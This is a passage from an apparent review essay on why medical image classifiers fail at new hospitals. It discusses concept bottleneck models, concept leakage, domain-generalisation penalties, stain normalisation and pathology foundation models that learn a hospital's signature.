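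The comparison is well controlled in one respect, because the small network that processes the maps is also an EfficientNet, so the two models differ mainly in their input. An outline of a nucleus has no colour, which plausibly protects the model from differences in stain. However, the paper gives a single accuracy for each model and doesn't specify whether it comes from the training hospitals or the unseen ones, so the gain may not have been measured under shift. On skin images from a single collection, with no shift between hospitals, the two models performed about equally. The tool-based model had an AUC of 0.770, against 0.784 for the other model, for telling benign from malignant lesions, and 0.918 against 0.912 for telling two broad types of lesion apart.

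Liu and colleagues also checked what the model relied on by erasing nuclei from the maps at random. The more they erased, the more patches the model classified as normal, which fits the fact that tumours tend to have densely packed nuclei. This suggests that if an unfamiliar stain caused the mapping program to miss nuclei, the model would be more likely to classify cancerous tissue as normal.

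## The case that concept detectors fail along with everything else

Sceptics accept that ground-glass opacity means the same thing in every hospital. But the label head receives only a score that a network computed from pixels, and the pixels change with the scanner, the staff and the patients. If the detector scores a finding incorrectly, the diagnosis is based on that error. Sceptics also argue that a score can carry information beyond the finding it is named after, such as which hospital took the image.

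### The same shift, several times over

A concept detector is an image classifier whose label is a finding, so whatever makes a diagnosis classifier fail can make a detector fail too. The networks that recognised a collapsed lung by the chest drain are an example of detectors that failed this way.

A concept-based model also needs several detectors to be right at once. Suppose a diagnosis requires reading five findings correctly, and the detectors err independently. If each detector is 95 per cent accurate, all five are right for 0.95⁵ ≈ 77 per cent of patients. If a new scanner lowers each detector's accuracy to 80 per cent, all five are right for 0.80⁵ ≈ 33 per cent.

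This calculation fits a strict checklist better than a linear label head, which adds up the findings and can still be right when one is wrong. Suppose every diseased patient has all five findings, no healthy patient has any, and the model follows the majority of its detectors. If each detector is 80 per cent accurate, the model diagnoses 94 per cent of patients correctly, so having more findings helps. But that figure also assumes independent errors. If an unfamiliar scanner makes the whole lung look hazy, all five detectors may err on the same patients. If they always err together, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time.

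Detectors can be the main source of error even without a domain shift. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used the same knee X-rays and ten findings as Koh and colleagues, with training and test images from the same collection. A label head predicted the arthritis grade with a typical error of 0.16 when it received the true findings, and 0.44 when it received the detector's scores. Most of the error therefore came from detecting the findings.

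### How two scores can reveal the hospital

Concept leakage can bring a false cue back even if every detector ranks patients well. Consider a hypothetical model that scores two findings, opacity and haziness, where every patient has both or neither. At hospital A, the two detectors give identical scores. At hospital B, the haziness score is 0.04 higher, perhaps because of the scanner's contrast.

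| Patient | Opacity score | Haziness score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, findings present | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Hospital A, findings absent | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Hospital B, findings present | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Hospital B, findings absent | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The difference identifies the hospital and is the same whether or not the patient has the findings. If most of the diseased training patients came from hospital B, the label head can lower its loss by computing

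100 × haziness − 100 × opacity − 2.

At hospital A, the sum is −2 for every patient, which the logistic function converts to a 12 per cent probability of disease. At hospital B, the sum is +2 for every patient, which gives 88 per cent. At a third hospital, where the haziness detector's output is 0.02 lower than the opacity detector's, the sum is −4 and every patient gets a probability of 2 per cent.

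Weights of 100 are extreme, and developers often penalise large weights, which makes this less likely. But a model with 150 findings could combine many small differences, each with a modest weight. KnoBo's penalty for weights with the wrong sign would do little to prevent this, because the wrong signs in this example would add only about 0.01 to its loss.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes almost all of this information about the hospital. Scores of 0.81 and 0.85 both become 1, and scores of 0.12 and 0.16 both become 0. Only images whose two scores fall on either side of 0.5, such as 0.48 and 0.52, still reveal the hospital.

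Suppose the opacity detector has learned to respond to the metal marker used at hospital B, because opacity was more common there in its training images. It scores X-rays 0.95 with the marker and 0.05 without it. Rounding turns these scores into 1 and 0, so the label head receives the hospital's identity labeled as "opacity". No adjustment to the scores can fix this, because the detector has learned to detect the marker instead of opacity.

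### Accurate predictions from irrelevant concepts

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* how much information a concept score can carry beyond the concept itself. Their task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the images, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and gave no information about whether a digit was odd. They trained the concept detector first, without the odd and even labels, and froze it. A second network then predicted odd or even from the two scores with 69 per cent accuracy, whereas the true concept values would have allowed only 50 per cent.

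This works because a score reflects how far an image is from the boundary between "four" and "not a four", as well as which side it is on. Some digits look more like a four than others, so small differences between low scores help identify the digit.

Concepts can leak information even when they are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues also defined concepts by dividing the images at random according to their pixel values. With 100 of these random concepts, a network told odd digits from even ones with 92 per cent accuracy using the detector's scores, and 78 per cent when the scores were rounded to yes or no. Rounding therefore reduces leakage, but a long list of yes-or-no answers can still describe an image in some detail. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, misreport this finding as showing that rounded concepts leak more.

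Another of the 2021 experiments simulates a checklist that omits a finding. The label was positive if at least two of three independent conditions held, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Predicting the label from the true values of those two conditions gave an AUC of 0.875. Using a jointly trained model's scores for them instead gave 0.999, because each score also carried information about the missing condition.

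Some newer designs make leakage easier still. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, examine models in which both the detector and the label head are linear. If f(x) is the list of features that a pretrained network computes from an image, W_c the detector's weights and W_f the label head's weights, the output is

W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x),

where W is the product of the two sets of weights. Two linear steps in a row amount to one, so the model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier on the image features. With random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as its "concepts", such a model was more than 85 per cent accurate on photographs of 100 kinds of object.

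A short list of concepts still restricts a linear model, because eight findings can pass on at most eight independent combinations of the features. With hundreds of concepts, the restriction hardly matters. Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step to the detector, so that changing the named concepts affects accuracy again. But a non-linear detector can learn a hospital's marker just as easily as a linear one.

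In medical images, the amount of leakage depends heavily on how developers train the model. Margeloiu and colleagues built knee models with only one finding each. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of a single finding gave a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the finding. Jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they achieved with all ten findings, so the score meant to represent one finding carried most of the information about the grade that the full model used.

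When the team trained the detectors without using the grade, the errors ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, about the same as with the true findings. This favours designs such as KnoBo, which fixes its detectors before it learns any diagnosis. The digit experiment shows that separate training doesn't always prevent leakage, but it removed most of the problem in the knee experiment.

### Whether detectors use the right part of the image

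A detector that scores "wing pattern" should depend on the wing. Margeloiu and colleagues drew heatmaps for detectors trained on the bird photographs and found that the wing-pattern heatmaps covered the whole bird, while the leg-colour heatmaps missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also uses heatmaps and concludes that detectors can score a part of a bird without needing to see it. But Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing heatmap methods are poorly suited to concept detectors.

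Covering parts of the image is a more direct test. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out either the part of the bird that a concept describes or an unrelated part, and measured how much the concept's score changed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change was 0.113 for the relevant part and 0.107 for the unrelated one. With the tail hidden, a detector could still score the tail's colour, apparently by inferring it from the head and body.

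The bird collection encourages this behaviour because a detector can recognise the species from any part of the bird and infer the tail label, which all members of the species share. On photographs of everyday scenes, where each image has its own labels, covering the relevant object changed the score by 0.144 and covering an unrelated one changed it by 0.095, a clearer difference than on the birds but still a small one. Raman and colleagues used no medical images, but X-ray findings are also usually labelled per image, so the everyday scenes are probably the better guide to how detectors would behave on X-rays.

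They also made pictures of triangles and squares whose positions and shapes were independent, so the detector had no correlation to exploit. Covering the relevant shape changed the score by 0.50 and covering another changed it by 0.05, roughly as one would hope. But a program that searched for the most disruptive change to the rest of the picture could move the score across its entire range. Such deliberately constructed changes are little guide to how a detector would handle a new scanner, so the first result is more relevant to domain shift.

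The difference between these tests suggests that correlated concepts are a cause. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models* (2023) finds that if two concepts usually occur together, a model may learn only one and use it to predict the other. Suppose most patients with fluid around the lung at the training hospital have heart failure, and therefore an enlarged heart. A detector could score the fluid based on the size of the heart. It would fail at a cancer hospital, where fluid often has another cause, even if both hospitals used the same scanner. Raman and colleagues found that a concept's score depended less on other concepts when the training images contained more combinations of concepts.

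### Measuring what leaks

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the diagnosis, c the true concepts and ĉ the model's scores for them. H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the diagnosis once the quantities after the bar are known. To estimate it, the team trains one classifier to predict the diagnosis from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together. If the first leaves 0.60 bits of uncertainty and the second leaves 0.35, the scores have leaked 0.25 bits. On synthetic data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates generally rose and fell as they should, though a few were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information.

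This measure doesn't reliably show whether a detector will fail under domain shift. A high value shows that the scores hold additional information about the diagnosis, but that information could be a real sign of disease missing from the checklist or it could be the hospital's marker. And a low value doesn't rule out a shortcut. If the marker and the opacity coincide in every image, a detector that responds only to the marker reproduces the true concept perfectly. The measured leakage is then zero because the scores add no information beyond the true concepts, but the detector still fails at a hospital where the marker and the opacity don't coincide.

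In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace leakage to the loss function. The usual loss penalises a score that fails to predict its concept but does not limit what else the score contains, so in principle one score could encode the entire image.

They propose an additional penalty that pulls the scores of all images with a finding towards one fixed value and the scores of all images without it towards another. One of their tests used Shapes3D, a collection of computer-generated scenes, with the object's shape as the label. The concept list omitted floor colour and wall colour, which they treated as relevant to the task, and orientation, which was irrelevant. The table shows the percentage of the uncertainty about these features that the models' internal scores removed, beyond what the true concepts revealed.

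| Model | Floor and wall colour | Orientation | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 45.5 | 42.7 | 100.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1 | 20.6 | 100.0 |
| Bottleneck with weak penalty | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Bottleneck with medium penalty | 0.2 | 0.0 | 32.2 |
| Bottleneck with strong penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.1 |

The ordinary bottleneck removed some of the unwanted information but kept much of it, including orientation, which was useless for the task. A scanner's contrast could remain in a medical model's scores in the same way, and the label head could use it if one scanner was used for sicker patients. The weak penalty removed most of the leakage without reducing accuracy, so even a small measured leak can account for a large share of a model's performance.

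The effect was much smaller on the bird photographs. The standard network and the bottleneck both scored 3.8 per cent on the measure for omitted attributes, and the strong penalty lowered this to 2.4 per cent but also reduced accuracy from 77.6 to 73.5 per cent. The penalty would remove the 0.04 difference in the invented example if the training set included both hospitals. It couldn't ensure that scores stay at their fixed values on an unfamiliar scanner, and the main experiments don't test this.

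### When correct answers hide wrong concepts

A model can also get every diagnosis right when its concepts don't match their names. Suppose a disease is present exactly when a patient has opacity or fluid, and a model with one unit named for each finding is trained only on the diagnosis. One unit could respond to either finding while the other never responds, and every diagnosis would still be correct.

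*Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes earlier research on these "reasoning shortcuts". That research derives conditions under which the training data leave only one possible meaning for each concept, apart from changes in the order of the concepts or the way their values are coded. The results apply to concepts and labels with a limited set of values. Labelling the findings rules out many false meanings, but labels can't distinguish opacity from a hospital marker if the two coincide in every labelled image. Adding more images of the same kind doesn't help, because the training set needs some in which only one of the two appears.

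Han and Kim's own experiment concerns ultrasound videos of the heart. The diagnosis was the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the main pumping chamber expels with each beat:

ejection fraction = 100 × (full volume − emptied volume) / full volume.

The two volumes were the concepts, and the model calculated the ejection fraction from them with this formula. The team trained it on 7,460 videos with only the correct ejection fractions as labels, then tested it on 1,276 others. Its average error was 6.9 percentage points, about the same as the 7.1 for a network that predicted the ejection fraction directly. But the concept model estimated the full volume of every heart at between 1.6 and 2.0 millilitres, when the true average was 91.6.

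This happens because ejection fraction depends only on the ratio of the two volumes. A heart that holds 100 millilitres when full and 40 when emptied has an ejection fraction of 60 per cent, and so does one that holds 2 and 0.8. Both pairs give the same loss, so training does not steer the model towards the real volumes. When the team added a loss term for the volumes in millilitres, the average error in the full volume fell from 89.8 to 25.8 millilitres, but the error in the ejection fraction rose to 7.3 points.

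Han and Kim call this the opposite of leakage, because the scores contain too little information instead of too much. The problem matters most for models that learn their concepts without labels, since labelling the volumes corrected most of the error. Even with labels, the predicted volumes varied only half as much as the real ones, possibly because the physical size of a pixel differs between scans. It differed by more than fivefold in a separate set the team examined. If so, a hospital with unusual settings could get volumes that are consistently too large or too small, but the experiment used a single dataset and included no new hospital.

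### Remedies, and the defence of leakage

Most remedies for leakage aim to make a model's reasoning easier to trust, and protect against domain shift only incidentally. Rounding the scores helps most with both, because it blocks information carried by small differences between them. It does not help when a detector has learned a marker, and rounding alone made little difference in Gao and colleagues' comparison of skin-lesion models.

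Another remedy is a side channel, like the second path in the hybrid post-hoc bottleneck. Sinha and Zhang explain that if the missing information has its own path, the concept scores don't need to carry it. Tapli and colleagues object that part of the diagnosis then depends on information a person can't read. Under domain shift, a side channel also lets false cues reach the diagnosis, which may be why the bottleneck with a side channel did so badly when Yan and colleagues reversed the link between age and disease.

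Some researchers now question whether leakage needs a remedy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real checklists are nearly always incomplete, which makes models without leakage less accurate, and that few users would accept this loss. With only 22 concepts, a bottleneck without leakage identified the species in 47.6 per cent of the bird photographs. A model with 500 additional unnamed units identified it in 73.3 per cent, and its concept scores were almost as accurate as the bottleneck's.

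The leaky model also used the concepts in much the same way as the model without leakage. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights in each model, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two training runs of the model without leakage agreed on 4.5. To achieve this, training included an extra loss term that measured the error in predicting the species after replacing every concept score with its true value.

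Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Localisation requires the information about each concept to stay in the part of the model that a person changes when correcting that concept. Sufficiency requires the leaked information R to contain everything in the image X that helps predict the label Y beyond the concepts C:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

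Sufficiency is a reasonable aim if everything in the image that predicts the diagnosis is a real sign of disease. But at a hospital where a metal marker is correlated with pneumonia, the marker carries information about the diagnosis, so a model must keep that information to satisfy sufficiency. Leakage can therefore be benign by this definition and still cause failures at another hospital. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about shortcuts and distribution shift are legitimate, but considers shortcuts a general problem of neural networks and leaves those concerns unanswered. The defence is about accuracy and interpretability at the site where the model was trained.

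Even there, the two conditions turned out to be too weak. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that correcting a concept can make the prediction worse by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. The label head has learned to use the leaked information together with the detector's mistakes, so replacing a mistaken score with the true value can lead to a worse prediction. The extra loss term reduced the harm from correcting every concept, but didn't reliably prevent harm from correcting only a few, which is what a busy doctor would do. Adding a second term, which penalises any correction that increases the error, substantially reduced the harm from these partial corrections.

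A remedy for domain shift has to change what the detector learns. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models* suggests training a separate detector for each concept and giving more weight to images that contain only one of two correlated concepts, and reports promising first results. Developers could likewise give more weight to X-rays that show either a hospital's marker or the finding, but not both, if they knew about the marker and had such X-rays. The same reweighting could also help an ordinary network trained to make the diagnosis directly.

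## The case for broader data and pretraining instead of a new architecture

Reweighting is one of several remedies that don't change a classifier's architecture. Developers can also train on images from more hospitals, vary the colours of the images or start from a better pretrained model. The case for these remedies is that they make a concept bottleneck unnecessary. On this view, classifiers fail at new sites because their training images were too uniform, or because the numbers a network extracts from an image (its features) mix signs of disease with traces of the scanner. A bottleneck changes how the model gets from features to a diagnosis, but it fixes neither problem.

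### Training on more hospitals

Training on images from more hospitals covers more scanners, stains and kinds of patients, so a new hospital's images are more likely to resemble the training images. Even a small number of varied slides helped several models in Chai and colleagues' tumour study.

Training on data from more hospitals can also weaken a shortcut, but only if the disease is about equally common at each hospital. When Zech and colleagues combined data from two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia, the hospital became a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

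Developers can correct for differences in disease rates between hospitals by reweighting the training images. Suppose hospital A supplies 300 diseased and 700 healthy images, and hospital B supplies 30 and 970. If each of the four groups has the same total weight in the loss, knowing the hospital no longer helps to predict the diagnosis. But each of B's 30 diseased images then counts as much as about 32 of its healthy ones, and a large network can memorise 30 images. If B has no diseased images, no choice of weights can separate the effect of the hospital from that of the disease.

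### Normalising and varying the images

Normalisation makes images from different sites look alike before they reach the classifier. One method, histogram matching, ranks an image's pixels by brightness and gives each one the brightness of the equally ranked pixel in a reference image. *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026) applies this to mammograms for grading breast density, using only the pixels inside the breast so that the black background has no effect. On two outside collections, the method significantly outperformed several established alternatives, including MixStyle, which blends the contrast and texture statistics of different training images inside the network.

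Normalisation can also remove medical information. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, so the share of bright pixels indicates density. Matching every image to the same reference would erase that information and leave only the arrangement of the bright areas. The best model still had an AUC of 0.983 in internal tests, so enough information remained for this task, but that may not be true for other tasks.

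Pathologists usually stain tissue with two dyes, haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Normalisation software estimates how much of each dye is present at every pixel. It first converts brightness to absorbance,

D = −log(I / I₀),

where I is the light that passes through the tissue and I₀ the light that would pass through empty glass. The absorbances of the two dyes add up, so

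D = hH + eE,

where H and E describe the dyes' colours at that laboratory and h and e are the amounts at that pixel. The software keeps h and e but replaces H and E with the colours from a reference slide. Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, note that this can fail when a new laboratory's slides look very different from the reference.

Stain augmentation makes the training images more varied. Each time the network receives a slide, the software randomly changes the strength of the haematoxylin and eosin stains by small amounts and keeps the label the same, so the network gains little by relying on an exact shade. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) compares 28 training algorithms on telling dividing cells from lookalikes in human and dog tumours, holding out one tumour type at a time. Stain augmentation was the most successful,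 and it requires no change to the architecture.

Developers can add random noise to X-rays during training. In *Noise Injection*, Mai and Hall (2025) trained a classifier to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia using 509 images from one Spanish hospital network. Over 31 training runs, noise raised the average AUC on images from four outside collections from 0.827 to 0.879, but lowered it from 0.886 to 0.858 on new images from the training source. The gap between the two therefore shrank partly because the model got worse on images from the training source, and partly because it improved on outside images.

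The benefit of scanner normalisation probably depends on the type of scan. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024), a change of scanner reduced performance in 11 of 14 settings. The losses were largest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT, so it has less to correct in CT.

A generative model can also supply synthetic images of groups that are rare in the training set. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained generators to produce images for a chosen diagnosis and patient group. Adding these images to the real ones improved classifiers of tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs, especially for underrepresented groups in images from other sources. However, a generator learns what a disease looks like in a rare group from only a few real examples,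 so it can't supply a form of the disease that none of them shows.

### Penalising differences between hospitals

Domain-generalisation algorithms use images from several hospitals to train a model for hospitals that contributed none. Most of them add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

total loss = average loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. The algorithms differ mainly in what they penalise:

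- CORAL penalises differences between hospitals in the averages and correlations of the features.
- Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to identify the hospital from the features, and penalises features that let it succeed.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same label head is best at every hospital.
- V-REx penalises variation in the loss between hospitals.

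For example, suppose one model has losses of 0.20 and 0.40 at two hospitals, and another has 0.32 at both. The first scores better under ordinary training because its average loss is lower, at 0.30. V-REx adds λ times the variance of the losses, which is 0.01 for the first model and zero for the second. With λ = 10, the first model's total rises to 0.40 while the second's stays at 0.32, so the second scores better. GroupDRO, a related method, gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss instead of adding a penalty.

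*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compares ordinary training with eight algorithms designed to handle domain shift, under identical conditions, on seven collections of non-medical images. The ideas behind these algorithms are reasonable, but ordinary training matched or beat them on average.

Yu (2024) points out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that the field had no common procedure for training and testing, which partly explains the gains reported in earlier papers. In the 2020 comparison, ordinary training averaged 67.0 per cent when the researchers chose its settings using validation images from the training domains, and 63.8 per cent when they did so by holding out one training domain at a time. A new algorithm could easily appear three points better because its developers had chosen its settings differently.

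Many papers also compared their algorithm with a poorly tuned baseline. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) improved ordinary training by more than 5 per cent with one network and more than 15 per cent with another, just by adjusting choices such as training length, starting weights and standard safeguards against overfitting.

The penalties can also do harm. In Zech and colleagues' study, pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH. A feature that detected pneumonia perfectly would therefore be active far more often at Mount Sinai, and CORAL or adversarial training would penalise it for that difference. Comparing features only among patients with the same diagnosis avoids this problem. But a disease can look different at different sites, and Abdelsamea and colleagues warn that strong invariance may suppress differences between groups that matter for diagnosis.

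*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) confirms the disappointing result on medical data. On chest X-rays, with a Spanish dataset as the unseen site, no domain generalization algorithm consistently outperformed ordinary training, and many did significantly worse. On intensive-care records, the test hospitals were no harder than the training hospitals, and a stronger penalty could significantly reduce performance there.

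*Domain Adversarial RetinaNet as a Reference Algorithm* (2021) describes one exception, a detector of dividing cells that adversarial training improved on unseen scanners without much loss on familiar ones. But in an earlier experiment on the same task, reported in *Learning Domain-Invariant Representations of Histological Images*, colour augmentation gave the best results on slides from the training laboratories, and adversarial training added nothing on those slides.

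### Newer medical benchmarks

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 show somewhat better results for these algorithms, though the gains are modest and often uncertain. *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes the study with the clearest gain, published in the *Journal of Imaging Informatics in Medicine*. The study compared six algorithms with ordinary training, holding out one domain at a time. The best, Fish, favours changes to the network that lower the loss at several sites at once. It raised the average out-of-domain AUC for grading the aggressiveness of prostate cancer on MRI from 0.613 to 0.678, a statistically significant gain. Results on breast density also improved.

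An AUC of 0.678 is still low, and performance on unfamiliar scanners remained worse than on familiar ones. Prostate MRI models can do much better on outside data when the task is easier. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports an external AUC of 0.89 for a model that detects prostate cancer instead of grading it.

The advantage over ordinary training was less certain in Hua and Zhou's comparison of ten algorithms, all using the same network, on microscope images of possible mouth cancer. Their own method, which combines MixStyle, stain augmentation and a penalty for differences within each diagnosis, had the highest AUC (0.906), but its lead over the strongest alternatives was not statistically decisive.

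The five "centres" in that test were also simulated by recolouring images from one public collection. When Hua and Zhou tried the trained models on 150 patients from other institutions, every method's performance fell to chance. They attribute this to the scale of the new images, which showed a different field of view, and conclude that a simulated change of stain can't be used to estimate performance in a clinic.

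In *Causally Guided Gaussian Perturbations for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Medical Imaging*, Pei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Camelyon17, the lymph-node collection from five Dutch hospitals. They trained a second network to estimate which parts of each image matter for the diagnosis, then added random noise mainly to the other parts. The table gives percentage accuracy at the unseen hospital. FeAT is an earlier method that encourages a network to learn more varied features. IRMX combines IRM with V-REx.

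| Algorithm | Starting from ordinary training | Starting from FeAT | FeAT with guided noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 75.7 | 78.0 | 81.2 |
| IRMX | 73.5 | 76.9 | 80.7 |
| GroupDRO | 76.1 | 80.4 | 81.9 |
| V-REx | 71.1 | 75.1 | 81.4 |

With guided noise, the four algorithms were within 1.2 points of each other, compared with 5.0 points in the first column. This favours the view that varied images matter more than the penalty. However, the standard deviations across training runs were mostly about 3 points or more, so GroupDRO's 1.5-point gain could easily be chance. Pei and colleagues also took the first two columns from an earlier paper, and none of the twelve combinations is ordinary training alone.

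*A Text-Guided Lesion Mining Vision–Language Ordinal Classification Framework for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* reports that a model trained with language supervision averaged 58.6 per cent accuracy across six held-out collections of retinal photographs, compared with 54.6 per cent for a competing model. The competing model's score came from an earlier benchmark, and reusing published scores in this way is common. Some algorithms now appear to beat ordinary training on some medical tasks, but none does so reliably enough for a hospital to skip testing on its own images.

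### Foundation models that recognise the hospital

Pretraining may reduce failures under domain shift more than any training penalty does. Developers of pathology foundation models train a network on very large numbers of unlabelled tissue images, for example by training it to produce similar features from two altered copies of the same image. Another team can then freeze the network and fit a small classifier to its features, which takes far fewer labelled slides than training a whole network.

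Broader data can make a classifier considerably more robust at new sites, as Chai and colleagues found with slides from many laboratories. Hua and Zhou found that a frozen pathology model closed part of the performance gap caused by staining, but not the gap caused by a change in magnification. Applying their own invariance method to the same frozen features raised the AUC from 0.923 to 0.934, so pretraining and invariance methods can be used together. Medical pretraining doesn't always help, and it gave no clear advantage in Asare's brain MRI benchmark.

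The main difficulty is that these models also learn to recognise the hospital. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 small tissue images, covering five kinds of cancer from five medical centres. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar features and calculated

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre,

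adding up the neighbours over all images. A neighbour can count in both totals. If an average of 30 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75, which means that the centre influences the features more than the cancer does.

Only one model, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93, Phikon 0.84 and its successor Phikon-v2 0.74, so a newer model isn't necessarily more robust. A linear classifier identified the medical centre from the models' features with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy, and it was less accurate at identifying the cancer type for every model. With Phikon-v2, its accuracy was 99.3 per cent for the centre and 83.0 per cent for the cancer type.

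Features that reveal the hospital don't have to affect the diagnosis, so de Jong and colleagues looked at the errors. They classified each image by the cancer type of its nearest neighbours. When this gave the wrong answer, they checked where the misleading neighbours came from. They limited this check to breast and colon cancer, for which they had images from all five centres, so by chance about one misleading neighbour in five should have come from the same centre as the image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 per cent of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre. A linear classifier could in principle have ignored the features that identify the centre, but it was also wrong more often on the images that the nearest-neighbour method got wrong because of the centre.

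*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, in a benchmark called PathoROB. All 20 models were affected. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where part of the team works, reports that a classifier could identify the hospital from the models' features with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy. In one example, a model confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that had supplied mostly normal tissue in training.

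PathoROB uses a revised index on which 1 means full robustness, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). This supports the case for broader data, although these models also tend to be newer and larger. Normalising the stains and correcting the features for each hospital's typical values reduced the loss of accuracy between centres but did not eliminate it.

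More recent work suggests that developers can remove much of the signature by training the model further. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models, without using diagnostic labels. The table shows five of them and the average of all ten. The last two columns give the average score on 63 whole-slide tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting mutations.

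| Model | PathoROB index before | After | Slide tasks before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 | 0.89 | 54.5 | 56.7 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 55.6 | 57.3 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.89 | 0.92 | 54.0 | 55.8 |
| Average of ten | 0.72 | 0.87 | 54.9 | 56.6 |

Before the extra training, Phikon-v2's features for the Dutch lymph-node images grouped partly by hospital and not by whether the tissue was cancerous. Afterwards, they mostly separated cancerous from normal tissue and no longer grouped by hospital. The extra training included no images from any of the five hospitals, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar sites.

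This is good evidence that pretraining doesn't inevitably produce a site signature. It also counts against the worry that removing the signature would remove biological information, since the average score on the slide tasks rose for all ten models. But the paper's headline performance gain of 43 per cent is misleading, because it comes from the models' rankings. The average score rose by only 1.7 points.

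Filiot and colleagues work for Waiv, the company that released two of the improved models, and the main text of their paper doesn't describe the training procedure. They acknowledge that the index measures how the features are organised, not diagnostic accuracy at a new hospital. An independent group, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), achieved a similar reduction in dataset-specific information in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* by training a small add-on with strong augmentation.

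### Adapting a model to one hospital

A hospital can adapt an existing model to its own images, so it doesn't need one that works everywhere. The easiest way is to retrain only the last layer. The developer freezes the rest of the network, collects a modest set of labelled images in which the shortcut doesn't predict the diagnosis, and fits a new linear layer to the network's features. With 2,048 features and two diagnoses, this requires fitting about 2,000 numbers instead of many millions.

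Retraining the last layer works if the features already contain the real signs of disease and the old layer gave them too little weight. Phikon-v2 seems to meet the first condition, since its features identify the cancer type fairly well, though they identify the centre better. But de Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully remove the centre's influence at this stage, because the same features may carry information about both the centre and the disease. Their linear classifier's errors support this doubt. Its training images included several centres for every cancer type, yet it still tended to fail on the images whose centre made them misleading.

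A hospital with no labels can still use its images. One method subtracts the difference between the average features at the new hospital and those at the training site. Filiot and colleagues examined the same tissue samples scanned on seven machines and found that changing the scanner mostly shifted all the features by a similar amount, which this method can correct. Subtraction isn't enough by itself, because the extra training improved the matching of images across scanners starting well before the network's final features.

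Subtracting averages can also do harm when the disease is more common at one site than another. Suppose a feature is 1 for every diseased patient and 0 for every healthy one, so a model with a threshold of 0.5 makes no errors at either site. At the training site 10 per cent of patients are diseased, so the feature's average is 0.1. At a specialist clinic 70 per cent are, so the average is 0.7. Matching the clinic's average to the training site's subtracts 0.6 from every clinic patient's value. Diseased patients there then have a value of 0.4, which is below the threshold, and the model misses all of them.

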